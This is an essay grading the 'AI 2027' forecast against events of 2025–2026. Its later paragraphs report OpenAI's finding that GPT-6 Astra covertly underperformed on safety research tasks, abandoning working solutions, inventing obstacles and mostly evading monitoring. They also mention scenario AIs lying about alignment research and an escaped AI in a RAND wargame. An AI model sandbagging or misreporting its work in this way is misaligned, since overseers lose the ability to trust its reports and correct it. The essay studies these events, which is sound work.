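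In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, which starts 21 months and ends 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. If events move at 65% of that pace, these become 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which puts the transition between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

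Progress then sped up. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought the length of programming tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. In November, the evaluation organisation METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Grading the scenario only on 2025 may therefore make it look further ahead of reality, and so more wrong, than grading it later would.

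Kokotajlo had some success earlier with a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo's post was published before the events and anyone can compare it with what happened.

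These grades test the scenario's predictions by measuring how quickly the developments it describes are happening. An important event that the scenario left out has no predicted date, so it can't lower the score. Finding omissions requires starting from actual events and checking whether the scenario included them.

### Two events of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare described this in an October 2026 article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

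In RAND's October 2025 report on Robot Insurgency, the players wanted ways to shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure, and they thought the government would need help from AI companies to understand a dangerous model. The report does not mention export controls or a government order to withdraw a model, partly because the AI in the scenario has already escaped and withdrawing it would achieve little. But the exercise was about how Washington would react to an AI crisis, and it did not suggest either measure.

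The European sessions came closer. Their players discussed restricting access to FlowGPT and the downsides of acting against a company that the state had supported. The sessions must have taken place before Anthropic's models returned on 1 July 2026, but RAND published its report that same day, so the report isn't a record from before the event. In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote about the difficulty of aligning corporate and national interests, which fits the dispute but would also fit almost any other between a government and an AI company.

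The second event is a discovery about AI itself. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as making AI more capable. The difference was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance.

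The Robot Insurgency report doesn't mention this possibility either. In every session, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI, but the report doesn't discuss whether the defending AI would do its best.

*AI 2027* has a better claim, because it anticipated that an AI might secretly undermine the research meant to make it safe. TBPN Digest's *AI-2027 scenario* (2025), a summary from the day after the scenario came out and 19 months before OpenAI's report, says that misaligned AI systems in it lie about alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The motive in OpenAI's case seems to have been different. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but it connects the poor work with ethical doubts and thinks that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

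By April 2025, researchers already used the word "sandbagging" for an AI deliberately performing below its ability. OpenAI found its own case after staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then gave it matched tasks to measure the difference. Knowing about sandbagging, from research or a scenario, may have helped them recognise it.
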